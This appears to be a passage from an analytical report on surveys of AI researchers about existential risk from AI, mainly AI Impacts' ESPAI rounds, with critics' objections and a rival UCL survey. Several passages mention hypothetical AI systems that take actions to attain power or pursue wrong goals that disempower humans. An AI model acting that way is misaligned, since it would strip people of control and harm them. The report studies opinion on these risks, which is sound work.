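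Respondents were assigned to the three versions at random, so the three groups should hold much the same mix of views. Grace uses this to combine the versions. If the median respondent in one group sees a 5 per cent chance of disaster within a century, the median for all of time should also be at least 5 per cent. Comparing the versions also reveals an inconsistency. The loss-of-control version covers only one route to disaster, so its median should be no higher than the general version's, but it was 10 per cent against 5. A later section on wording covers how much such gaps damage the results.

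Random assignment leaves some ordinary sampling error. If a share *p* of *n* respondents give a certain answer, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For a share near one half, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points among the 1,321 people who answered the general version in 2023. It is about 8 points for 2022, when only 149 people answered that version and 162 the loss-of-control version, because AI Impacts gave most respondents other questions. The formula doesn't account for differences between respondents and people who never opened the survey, which could be much larger.

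### The results side by side

The table gives the main risk results of all five surveys. "Long-run" is the probability that respondents gave to "extremely bad" in the question about long-run impact. The last column gives the share of respondents who put the probability at 10 per cent or more. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
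|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | Long-run | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2019 (Zhang's team) | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | Long-run, other definition | – | 2% | – | – |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | Long-run | – | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | | | | General | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| | | | | Loss of control | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | Long-run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
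| | | | | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | – |
| | | | | Loss of control | about 660 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| | | | | Within 100 years | about 660 | 5% | 14.4% | – |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 used) | 10% | General | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| | | | | All three direct versions | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

The 2022 mean of 14 per cent comes from a weak source, a trader's comment on a prediction-market page copied by Mantic. It is still plausible, because the 2022 row also shows that almost half of respondents gave 10 per cent or more, and such a group can easily average 14 per cent.

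The 2023 and 2024 response rates use different counts of the people invited. For 2023, AI Impacts left out 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed, and divided the replies by the remaining 18,459. The 2024 rate uses every address the team wrote to. Calculated that way, the 2023 rate would be 14 per cent, so the drop to 10 per cent in 2024 is a little smaller than it looks in the table. It is still steep, and response rates have fallen with every survey listed.

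As with the ten invented answers, some very high answers raise the mean well above the median. In the general version for 2023, the mean was more than three times the median. Respondents also disagreed widely. On the long-run question that year, 42 per cent of them gave "extremely bad" a probability below 5 per cent, while 38 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent.

Experience makes a modest difference to these answers. In 2023, 58 per cent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 48 per cent of those who had spent twenty years or more in their field and 56 per cent of those with more than 10,000 citations.

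Zhang's team got the lowest median in the table, 2 per cent, from much the same kind of people, researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. The different wording or the different year may have lowered the figure, but the result is still a reason not to treat 5 per cent as a fixed property of the profession. A median of 2 per cent still means that at least half of those who answered gave an extremely bad outcome a 2 per cent chance or more.

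### The 2024 survey and its late publication

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them about 21 months later, in September 2026. The 2024 survey had fewer respondents than the 2023 survey, with 2,052 replies before any exclusions compared with 2,778 respondents in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* nevertheless describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers conducted at the time, on the same web page that lists the 2023 figure.

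The team had invited some people by mistake and later removed their replies, which made up 472 of the 2,052 received, or 23 per cent. If the mistaken addresses made up a similar share of the whole mailing, the response rate among genuine authors would still be about 10 per cent. If people invited by mistake were more likely to reply, the true rate would be lower, but not below 8 per cent, which is the remaining 1,580 respondents as a share of all the addresses.

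Press reports differ on how many people answered the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a mean of 18 per cent and a median of 10, and says that 1,489 people answered it. Portfolio reports that 1,489 is the total for the three versions together. That fits the survey's design, since 1,489 is 94 per cent of the 1,580 respondents, almost exactly the proportion who answered some version in 2023. Smartmania's error overstates the sample for that one question but hardly affects the reported average, since the mean was 18.3 per cent for the general version and 18.2 for the three combined.

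Of the 1,489 researchers who answered, 51 per cent put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

### How far opinion moved

The median for the general version was 5 per cent in 2022 and 2023 and doubled to 10 per cent in 2024. The other figures show a much smaller change in researchers' estimate of the risk over that year.

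For 2023, one can combine the three versions by weighting each mean by its number of answers:

(1,321 × 16.2 + 660 × 19.4 + 655 × 14.4) ÷ 2,636 ≈ 16.6 per cent.

The combined mean in 2024 was 18.2 per cent, a rise of less than 2 points.

Across the three versions of the question, between 44 and 48 per cent of respondents in 2023 answered 10 per cent or more. This combined share is inferred from a passage of the 2023 paper, quoted by IFLScience, that gives a range of 41.2 to 51.4 per cent depending on the version. The 51.4 per cent must belong to the loss-of-control version, because the other two had medians of 5 per cent, so no more than half of their respondents can have answered 10 per cent or more. The 41.2 per cent belongs to one of those two, and the share for the other must be between 41.2 and 50 per cent.

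The share answering 10 per cent or more rose by between three and seven points, to 51 per cent. Sampling error alone could produce a difference of about three points between groups of this size, so a real increase is likely but not certain. The median exaggerated the change because people answer in round numbers, so it usually jumps straight from 5 to 10 per cent once more than half of them say 10 or more.

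The opposite happened a year earlier. The median on the long-run question stayed at 5 per cent from 2022 to 2023, and Grace cites the steadiness of such figures as a sign that the survey is sound. But the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent, more than sampling error would explain, and the mean apparently fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Very worried researchers had become a smaller share of the profession, or at least of the sample. The medians alone suggest no change in 2023 and a doubling in 2024, but concern fell noticeably on one question and then rose modestly on another.

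Expected dates moved much further. The combined forecast for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 one. It then dropped to 2047 in 2023, after a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to 2042 in 2024. The forecast for full automation of labour moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Respondents brought the arrival of HLMI forward by 13 years in a single round without becoming more pessimistic about its effects. These answers are consistent, because respondents answer the long-run question on the assumption that HLMI exists, and someone may well believe that its dangers are the same whenever it comes. The pattern suggests that most respondents were not relying on having several extra decades to prepare.

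AI Impacts has kept nearly all the questions identical since 2016, so changes in wording did not cause these shifts. But the long-run question was the only risk question in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts added the general and loss-of-control versions in 2022 and the 100-year version in 2023. Only the long-run question can therefore show a trend over the whole period, and its median was 5 per cent in each of the first three rounds.

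### What else they thought about danger

In the 2023 survey, 1,322 respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about machines with slightly wrong objectives and were asked whether it points to an important problem. Five per cent said it was not a real problem, and 9 per cent said it was real but unimportant. Of the rest, 32 per cent called it moderately important, 41 per cent very important, and 13 per cent among the most important problems in the field.

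Respondents were less keen to start work now on the problem Russell describes. About 31 per cent thought working on it today was more valuable than working on other AI problems, 30 per cent thought it was less valuable, and the rest saw no difference. More than half expected it to be harder than other problems. A researcher can think Russell's point is important without wanting colleagues to abandon their current work.

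Support for safety research in general was broader. In 2023, 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to give it more or much more priority, as did 72 per cent in 2024. This may be partly because the question's definition of safety research was wide. Its examples included work on long-term existential risks, but also making models easier to interpret, reducing biases and finding policies that would spread the benefits of AI. A respondent could support these other aims without being concerned about extinction.

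Of the eleven scenarios, the spread of false information caused the most concern in 2023, when 86 per cent of respondents thought it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The manipulation of public opinion followed at 79 per cent. The same two led in 2024, at 83 and 77 per cent. A powerful AI with badly set goals, the kind of disaster that occupies Bostrom and Russell, was well below them at 46 per cent. Still, AI Impacts notes that in 2023 every scenario worried at least a third of respondents.

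### High hopes in the same answers

The four other numbers that each respondent gave deserve as much attention as the 5 per cent for "extremely bad". The next table compares the 2023 answers with those of the 29 most-cited authors in the Oxford poll, for which Müller and Bostrom published only means.

| Outcome of HLMI | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Most-cited authors 2012–2013, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
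| Extremely good | 10% | 23% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 13% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% | 8% |

The medians add up to only 75 per cent. Each is the middle of a separate list of answers, so together they do not describe any actual person and need not add up to 100. The means do add up to 100, with 52 per cent for the two good outcomes and 27 per cent for the two bad ones.

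The 2,704 conference authors gave the worst outcome an average probability within a percentage point of the average from 29 eminent researchers a decade earlier. This may be a coincidence, because the definitions of HLMI differ and 29 is a small sample. The two columns of means differ most clearly in the milder answers, where the conference authors were less inclined to expect a result that is good on balance.

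Optimism also fell somewhat within Grace's own series, mainly because the median for "extremely good" dropped from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2023. Over the same period, the median for "on balance bad" rose from 10 to 15 per cent, and the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5 per cent.

Many respondents also expressed both hope and fear. Grace and colleagues report that 68 per cent of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. This group made up about a third of all respondents. Across the whole sample, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, so about four in five of the respondents who were not optimists must have done so. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

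AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 38 per cent chose a faster pace, 35 per cent a slower one and 27 per cent the current speed. By the end of 2024, 34 per cent chose faster and 34 per cent slower. The share who wanted progress to be much slower had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

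## The case that the surveys show real concern inside the field

Supporters use the surveys to make two arguments. Katja Grace makes the modest one, which is that some people who work in AI do worry about an existential risk from it, contrary to the belief that nobody does. The stronger argument is that the median answer of 5 or 10 per cent is an estimate of the danger itself, and that governments should act on it. The modest argument requires much less of the surveys, and most objections to them weaken only the stronger one.

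### Grace's argument

Besides her policy reason for the surveys, Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that even uncertain answers can show that "the default assumption in confident safety was mistaken". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People assume that AI researchers are not worried, and they take comfort from this.
2. The comfort is justified only if the assumption is true.
3. Asked individually, many researchers give a substantial probability to extinction or something comparable.
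4. So the comfort has lost its basis.

None of these steps requires the researchers to be right about AI. They only have to mean what they answered.

Grace then goes a little further and says the result makes a case for investigating the concern seriously. For that, the researchers' worry has to be at least some evidence of danger. Anyone who took comfort from their calm has already granted this, as a small calculation shows. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is dangerous. They think the field would be calm with 80 per cent probability if AI were safe, and with 40 per cent probability if it were dangerous. Learning that researchers are calm lowers their estimate of the danger to about 5 per cent:

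(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 5%.

Learning that researchers are worried raises it to 25 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

The inputs are invented, and different ones could make the shift tiny. But its direction is fixed for anyone who would count researchers' calm as evidence of safety, because they must then count worry as evidence of danger. A critic can avoid this by holding that researchers know no more than anyone else about whether AI is dangerous, and so would be equally calm or worried either way. That position is consistent, but a critic who holds it can't cite researchers' calm as reassurance.

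### How many worried researchers it takes

A single worried researcher, such as Stuart Russell, is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried. But sceptics like Oren Etzioni had claimed only that few experts saw a threat. So to be of much interest, the modest version also has to show that more than a few experts are worried, which requires some idea of how many are.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58 per cent of the 2,704 people who answered the long-run question, or about 1,570 researchers, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Even if everyone else who received the invitation put the danger at zero, those researchers would still be 8.5 per cent of the 18,459 people contacted. The median for the field would then be zero, and the survey would not support the claim that the typical researcher sees a real risk. But more than 1,500 people who published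 at conferences in a single year are too many to describe as a handful of eccentrics.

Even a survey that critics cite against AI Impacts does not refute the modest claim that some AI researchers are seriously concerned about extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its own title with "Our survey suggests not", because only 3 per cent of researchers raised existential risk. Portfolio explains that this was an open question about respondents' main concern, in a study of more than 4,000 people. If most of them answered it, over a hundred researchers named existential risk unprompted. Responsible AI UK adds that a larger group was worried about the control or "alignment" of future advanced AI, meaning whether its goals match what people intend. The 3 per cent figure counts much more strongly against the claim that extinction is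 the typical researcher's main concern.

### What researchers believe about each other

Without surveys, outsiders learn about the field's opinions from whoever speaks most. In TIME's short profile *Katja Grace*, Grace says that listening to "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" gives quite a different picture from asking researchers across the field. She thinks that without the surveys people might have been "more wrong about what AI researchers think".

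In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in their own field, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They published the results as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* The survey targeted people who had co-authored at least two computational linguistics papers between 2019 and 2022, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Megosztja a kutatókat a mesterséges intelligencia emberiségre gyakorolt hatása* (2022). Of those eligible, 327 people responded, or roughly 5 per cent.

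Among these respondents, 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This figure can't be compared with the probabilities in the ESPAI, because someone who sees a one-in-a-hundred chance could call it plausible, and a nuclear war might leave most of humanity alive. It is still useful evidence because the survey had different organisers and a largely different group of researchers. The question was also one of many about disputes within the field, such as whether language models understand language, so the subject of catastrophe probably had little effect on who took part. Magyar Nemzet repeats the website IFLScience's view that the figure may even be good news, since "only" 36 per cent agreed. That is fair as a point about the majority, but the figure doesn't support the belief that hardly anyone is worried.

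Michael's team also asked respondents to predict their colleagues' answers. Only 17 per cent agreed that larger versions of existing methods, given the computing power and data that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing, but respondents had predicted that 47 per cent would agree. They also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare systems, and underestimated how many of them valued ideas from other disciplines.

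These researchers review each other's papers and meet at the same conferences, yet they misjudged their colleagues' views on a central dispute in their subject by 30 points, perhaps because the believers in scale were more prominent. An insider's report that "nobody I know takes this seriously" is therefore poor evidence about the field, and so is a report that everyone is frightened. This is a good argument for asking researchers individually, even in an imperfect survey.

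### Safety research and Russell's problem

Other answers in the ESPAI also show concern, which helps because a probability is a strange thing to ask of someone who has never thought about the subject. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023. AI Impacts had already recorded 69 per cent in the summer of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, so the rise was not a reaction to chatbots or to the public warnings that followed them. TIME overstates the agreement when it writes that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise this work, since about three in ten did not want it given more priority.

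Because the definition of safety research was broad, the question about Russell's argument is better evidence of concern about the particular danger Bostrom and Russell describe. The share of respondents who called the problem very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39 per cent in 2016, the figure in Scott Alexander's article, to 54 per cent in 2023.

Opinion changed even more on whether to work on the problem now. In 2016, 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. By 2023 the two groups were almost equal in size. Most respondents still did not put Russell's problem ahead of others, and supporters who quote the 54 per cent should say so. But this is a demanding test, because respondents would have to rank someone else's problem above the ones they have chosen to spend their careers on.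 A respondent might also think the problem is grave but expect it to be easier to study once the machines in question are closer to being built.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worried, as supporters might say, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read about them.

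### From a median to a policy

The strong version of this case appears mostly in political argument. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by Washington State's public affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view in the AI Impacts survey as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". He also argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely, but a listener would naturally take the 10 per cent as the size of the danger.

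Four things have to be true for the number to carry a policy:

- The people who answered hold much the same views as the rest of the field.
- They meant the number they wrote, and they meant it about the outcome that the speaker names.
- Their estimate is close enough to the real risk to guide a decision.
- The proposed policy would reduce the risk by enough to justify its costs.

Supporters can defend the third premise by arguing that the estimate doesn't need to be very accurate. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Even if the researchers' figure is ten times too high, that leaves 40 million, and governments regulate many things that kill far fewer. Some of the 5 per cent stands for disempowerment rather than death, so the expected deaths would be lower, but few people would find that reassuring. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*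 (2026) makes the point by noting that almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk from a plane or a drug.

The comparison is imperfect because engineers estimate the risk of a plane from tests and flight records, whereas a 10 per cent estimate inside an AI laboratory can, as Axios also notes, be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to give a figure.

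The ESPAI asks for a number, and nearly all respondents give one, though some of those numbers may well mean "I don't know". Ignorance is no reason to relax, since a passenger who had no idea whether a plane was safe would be wise to stay on the ground. But the argument for concern then rests on ignorance, and "10 per cent" makes it sound as if it rests on a measurement.

Grace herself does not defend the strong version. The main objections, which later sections test, affect the two versions very differently:

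| Objection | Modest version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Most people invited did not answer | Little damage: over 1,500 worried authors remain even if all the others see no danger | Serious: the field's true median could be well below or above 5 per cent |
| Answers change with the wording | Little damage, unless people who wrote 5 per cent meant "practically never" | Serious: no single number is the field's estimate |
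| The direct questions include disempowerment | Almost none: both outcomes are existential risks | Serious when a speaker presents the figure as the chance that everyone dies |
| AI researchers cannot forecast such a risk | None to the point about reassurance, but the call to investigate loses support | Probably fatal |
| Respondents disagree widely | None: it never claimed a consensus | Serious: the median conceals both the zeros and the very high answers |

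### Whether worried researchers want to slow down

The fourth premise is about policy, on which the respondents disagree. In the 2024 ESPAI, 51 per cent answered the direct questions with 10 per cent or more, but only 34 per cent preferred slower progress. If the people who answered the two questions held the same mix of views, at least a third of those who gave 10 per cent or more did not want a slower pace. They may think that delay would let less careful developers catch up, or that AI will help with other dangers. Portfolio sensibly concludes that recognising the risk does not lead to any single regulatory approach.

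The wording of questions about the pace of AI development matters a good deal. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent favoured pushing ahead. A researcher can more easily reject the fastest possible development than call for development to be slower than it is today.

On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced models. This is almost certainly the poll that the online publication Cybernews conducted between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2 per cent of Cybernews's respondents said frontier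 development should slow down and 15.7 per cent supported a temporary suspension, a total of 54.9 per cent. "Stopping" is therefore too strong a word for the second option. Another 25.5 per cent wanted to keep the current pace.

Cybernews questioned only 103 people online, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including unreviewed preprints. That is a much looser requirement than a paper at one of the six ESPAI venues. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the 54.9 per cent does not establish a majority even if the respondents were a random draw from the field. Press coverage gives neither the exact question nor the response rate, which is needed to judge how selective the sample was. The timing may have mattered too. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* notes that the results appeared amid growing tension over AI safety, after an Anthropic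 researcher had publicly resigned and spoken of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade.

The other answers look similar to those in the larger surveys. Alliancy reports that more than four in ten gave a probability of at least 10 per cent to an AI catastrophe this century, and Playtech reports that 48.5 per cent expected a fairly or very good effect on humanity in the long run. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose misuse by people, 28.2 per cent chose structural effects such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and 20.4 per cent chose misaligned AI. Even if everyone who chose misaligned AI wanted to slow down or pause, about three in five of the people who wanted to do so must have been more worried about another risk.

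## The case that the surveys should not be used this way

Several researchers who received the 2023 survey publicly objected to it soon after the results appeared. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their complaints in early 2024, along with replies from Katja Grace. The critics object to the questions, the mailing list and the donors, and some think the publicity does harm by drawing attention away from more urgent problems.

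### Whether the questions presume the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI association AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer them. He said many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, though not every AI researcher believes it will. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

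He is right that the field does not assume such machines will be built. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a rival survey from University College London (UCL), reports that 51 per cent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest took neither side. The team did not define artificial general intelligence, so respondents may have had quite different machines in mind.

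Grace and colleagues answer that respondents made the assumption only "for the sake of the question". An engineer can likewise estimate how many houses would flood if a dam broke without expecting it to break. But it would be a mistake to quote such an estimate as the overall chance of disaster.

The direct extinction questions do not assume HLMI, so they provide a rough check on Dietterich's objection. If the assumption had produced the alarming numbers, dropping it should have lowered them. In 2023 the median was 5 per cent for both the long-run question and the general version of the direct one. The mean was 9 per cent with the assumption and 16 per cent without it. The two questions differ in other ways too, but the objection does not explain the 5 per cent.

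His remark that almost any result would sound alarming is harder to dismiss. A campaigner could have turned even a median of 0.1 per cent into 8 million expected deaths, and only a median of zero would have prevented this. But the same is true of any estimate, including one from the careful risk analysis that Dietterich would prefer.

He also said that the survey focused on "How much should we worry?" when researchers should be analysing the risks and setting policy to reduce them. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that this deserves "at least one survey". That is a sound defence of running the survey, since asking for opinions does not stop anyone from analysing the risks.

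### Extinction by what means

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. He also found it unclear what the AI in the scenarios could do and when.

Grace concedes part of this in the AI Impacts FAQ, where she lists the vagueness of the outcomes as one of the survey's main limitations and adds that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than "disempowerment" does.

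Leaving the cause open has the advantage, though, of including respondents who fear that terrorists will use AI to design viruses, which a question about rogue machines alone would have excluded. A life insurer can estimate a customer's chance of dying within ten years without naming a cause, but it has records of millions of earlier deaths. AI researchers have nothing comparable, so someone with no idea how AI might kill everyone has little basis for a number. Van Erven's objection therefore counts against the accuracy of the estimates more than against the wording of the question.

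The loss-of-control question and the question about Russell's argument did at least point to a mechanism. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and about 650 people judged each trait. The median answer was an even chance or better for every trait except "take actions to attain power".

Grace and colleagues point out that this trait is arguably the most sinister of the eleven, because a prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on it. It is also the trait respondents thought least likely. They can consistently doubt it and still give extinction a 5 per cent chance, since "less likely than not" allows probabilities well above 5 per cent. But anyone who cites the 5 per cent as an endorsement of that argument should mention the doubt as well.

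### Who is on the mailing list

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the choice of venues. AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six for its 2023 survey, partly in response to earlier complaints about its sample, but still left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Mitchell was invited anyway but ignored the email, as she generally does when people she doesn't know ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracts people who get less email, who tend to be junior.

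Long-serving researchers gave only somewhat lower answers, which is some reassurance about seniority. In the article, Grace does not reply directly to the point about ethics venues. She found that the four new venues barely changed the results, but this does not help much because none of them specialises in ethics.

In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave at least 5 per cent on the long-run question, so AI Impacts would have needed more than 430 extra respondents, all with lower answers, to bring the headline median below 5 per cent. At a 15 per cent response rate, that would have taken nearly 2,900 more invitations, probably more than two specialist conferences could supply.

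Mitchell's objection is stronger as a point about expertise. People who publish at FAccT study what AI does to society, which is what the long-run question is about. A typical NeurIPS author may know far more than they do about training a model, but far less about how institutions respond to one. Adding the ethicists would have made the respondents less typical of AI researchers as a whole, but perhaps better informed about part of the question.

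### The donors

AI Impacts has received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with available resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival. Scientific American names two of them, Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. The journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its funders.

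Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist who has studied the movement's work on AI, told the magazine that more and more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for the industry and regulation. She writes more bluntly in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, an article about a lecture that cited the 2022 survey, where she refers to "dubious survey stats" and accuses one of the lecturers, Tristan Harris, of "Panic-as-a-Business".

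Grace first replied, in Scientific American, that if the criticism is that her team are effective altruists, "it's probably hard to head off". She added that she had written what she considers one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that opinion at AI Impacts was more varied than people think.

She writes in her FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular donor. Much of the money raised for the survey went to the respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to the donors to reintroduce bias.

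This is a good reply to the charge that AI Impacts distorts its results. The team also published its questions and anonymised data, which lets critics look for signs of distortion. The reply is weaker against Weiss-Blatt's complaint about the agenda, because a donor who worries about extinction can fund people who already want to ask about it, without influencing the survey itself. Grace's remark that money is easy to find even supports the critics' case, since they think this subject gets too much funding.

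*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that UK Research and Innovation, a public body, funded the UCL survey, partly through a programme called Responsible AI. This removes the link to effective altruism, but a programme with that name has its own interests, and the UCL team's recommendations lean towards the harms that such programmes study.

### Attention as a limited resource

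Van Erven called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from "mundane but much more urgent issues". Other critics in the article mention discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The argument depends on politicians and the public having limited attention. If they do, each headline about extinction leaves less of it for harms that AI already causes, and the people harmed lose protection they would otherwise have had.

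AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder version of this argument. The organisation, which investigates the social effects of automated systems, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while existing models already need urgent regulation. It also thinks effective altruism and longtermism, a related school of thought concerned with the far future, receive outsized resources.

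Grace replied that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Which side is right depends on whether fear of extinction uses up legislators' patience or helps pass a law that also covers discrimination. Neither the critics nor Grace offers evidence about this in the article.

The survey does contain evidence about the researchers' own priorities, and most of it supports the critics. The table lists all eleven scenarios that 1,345 respondents rated in 2023, in the journal article's order, from most to least extreme concern. Dashes mark shares that the article shows only in a chart.

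| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Biased AI makes unjust situations worse, for example in hiring | – |
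| A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | – |
| People spend more time with AI and less with each other | – |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| AI with the wrong goals becomes powerful and reduces the human role in decisions | – |
| Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | – |

The two scenarios in which a machine has the wrong goals rank seventh and tenth. This ranking strongly supports the critics, and it comes from the survey they object to. Grace and colleagues caution that a respondent might rate a scenario highly because it would be disastrous or because it is likely. Deepfakes probably rank first because of their likelihood, as they were already common in 2023.

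The list also does not divide neatly into present harms and remote catastrophes. An engineered virus could kill enormous numbers of people, and a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent might count as "severe disempowerment". Each of these scenarios alarmed nearly three quarters of respondents.

The ranking also shows that many researchers hold both kinds of worry. If 86 per cent thought false information deserved serious concern, and 58 per cent gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, then at least 44 per cent must have done both.

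Critics seldom seem to mention another result that helps their case more than the ranking does. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven per cent said "almost entirely" and 44 per cent "to a large extent", so a majority thought much of the concern was misinformed. The question did not specify whose concerns or which risks, and a researcher could think that the public fears the wrong things while having fears of their own. The result still weakens campaigners' claims that the profession confirms public alarm.

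### The rival survey from University College London

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to find out what worries AI researchers without suggesting an answer. They think AI Impacts treated its respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides their diversity and uncertainty. The second criticism is overstated, because AI Impacts published the spread of answers and let respondents add their own scenarios to its list of eleven, and 115 did so. But a respondent who considers the probability of extinction meaningless had no good way to say so in a box for a percentage.

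The UCL team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories on a preprint website between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed a random 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024, offered no payment and sent two reminders. The pool included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, which partly meets Mitchell's objection. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

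Researchers answered an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and jobs at 7.1. Existential risk came up in about 126 answers, or 3.4 per cent, which the team rounds to 3.

With so many categories, none could be very large, and the totals depend on how one groups them. The team combines malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into a cluster of nearly 25 per cent, but does not combine existential risk with "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent), which would together make up to 8.4 per cent. That total would overstate how many people fear extinction, since one of the alignment answers is only about high-stakes decisions. With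 either grouping, extinction is the main worry of only a small minority of researchers.

AI Impacts published Grace's criticism of the survey's method in October 2025. She says that UCL's response rate was 4 per cent against her 15, that the team reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, that its choice of population was not transparent, and that it apparently excluded 20 per cent of completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6 per cent. The difference comes from what each side counts:

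| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Started | 2,778 (15%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
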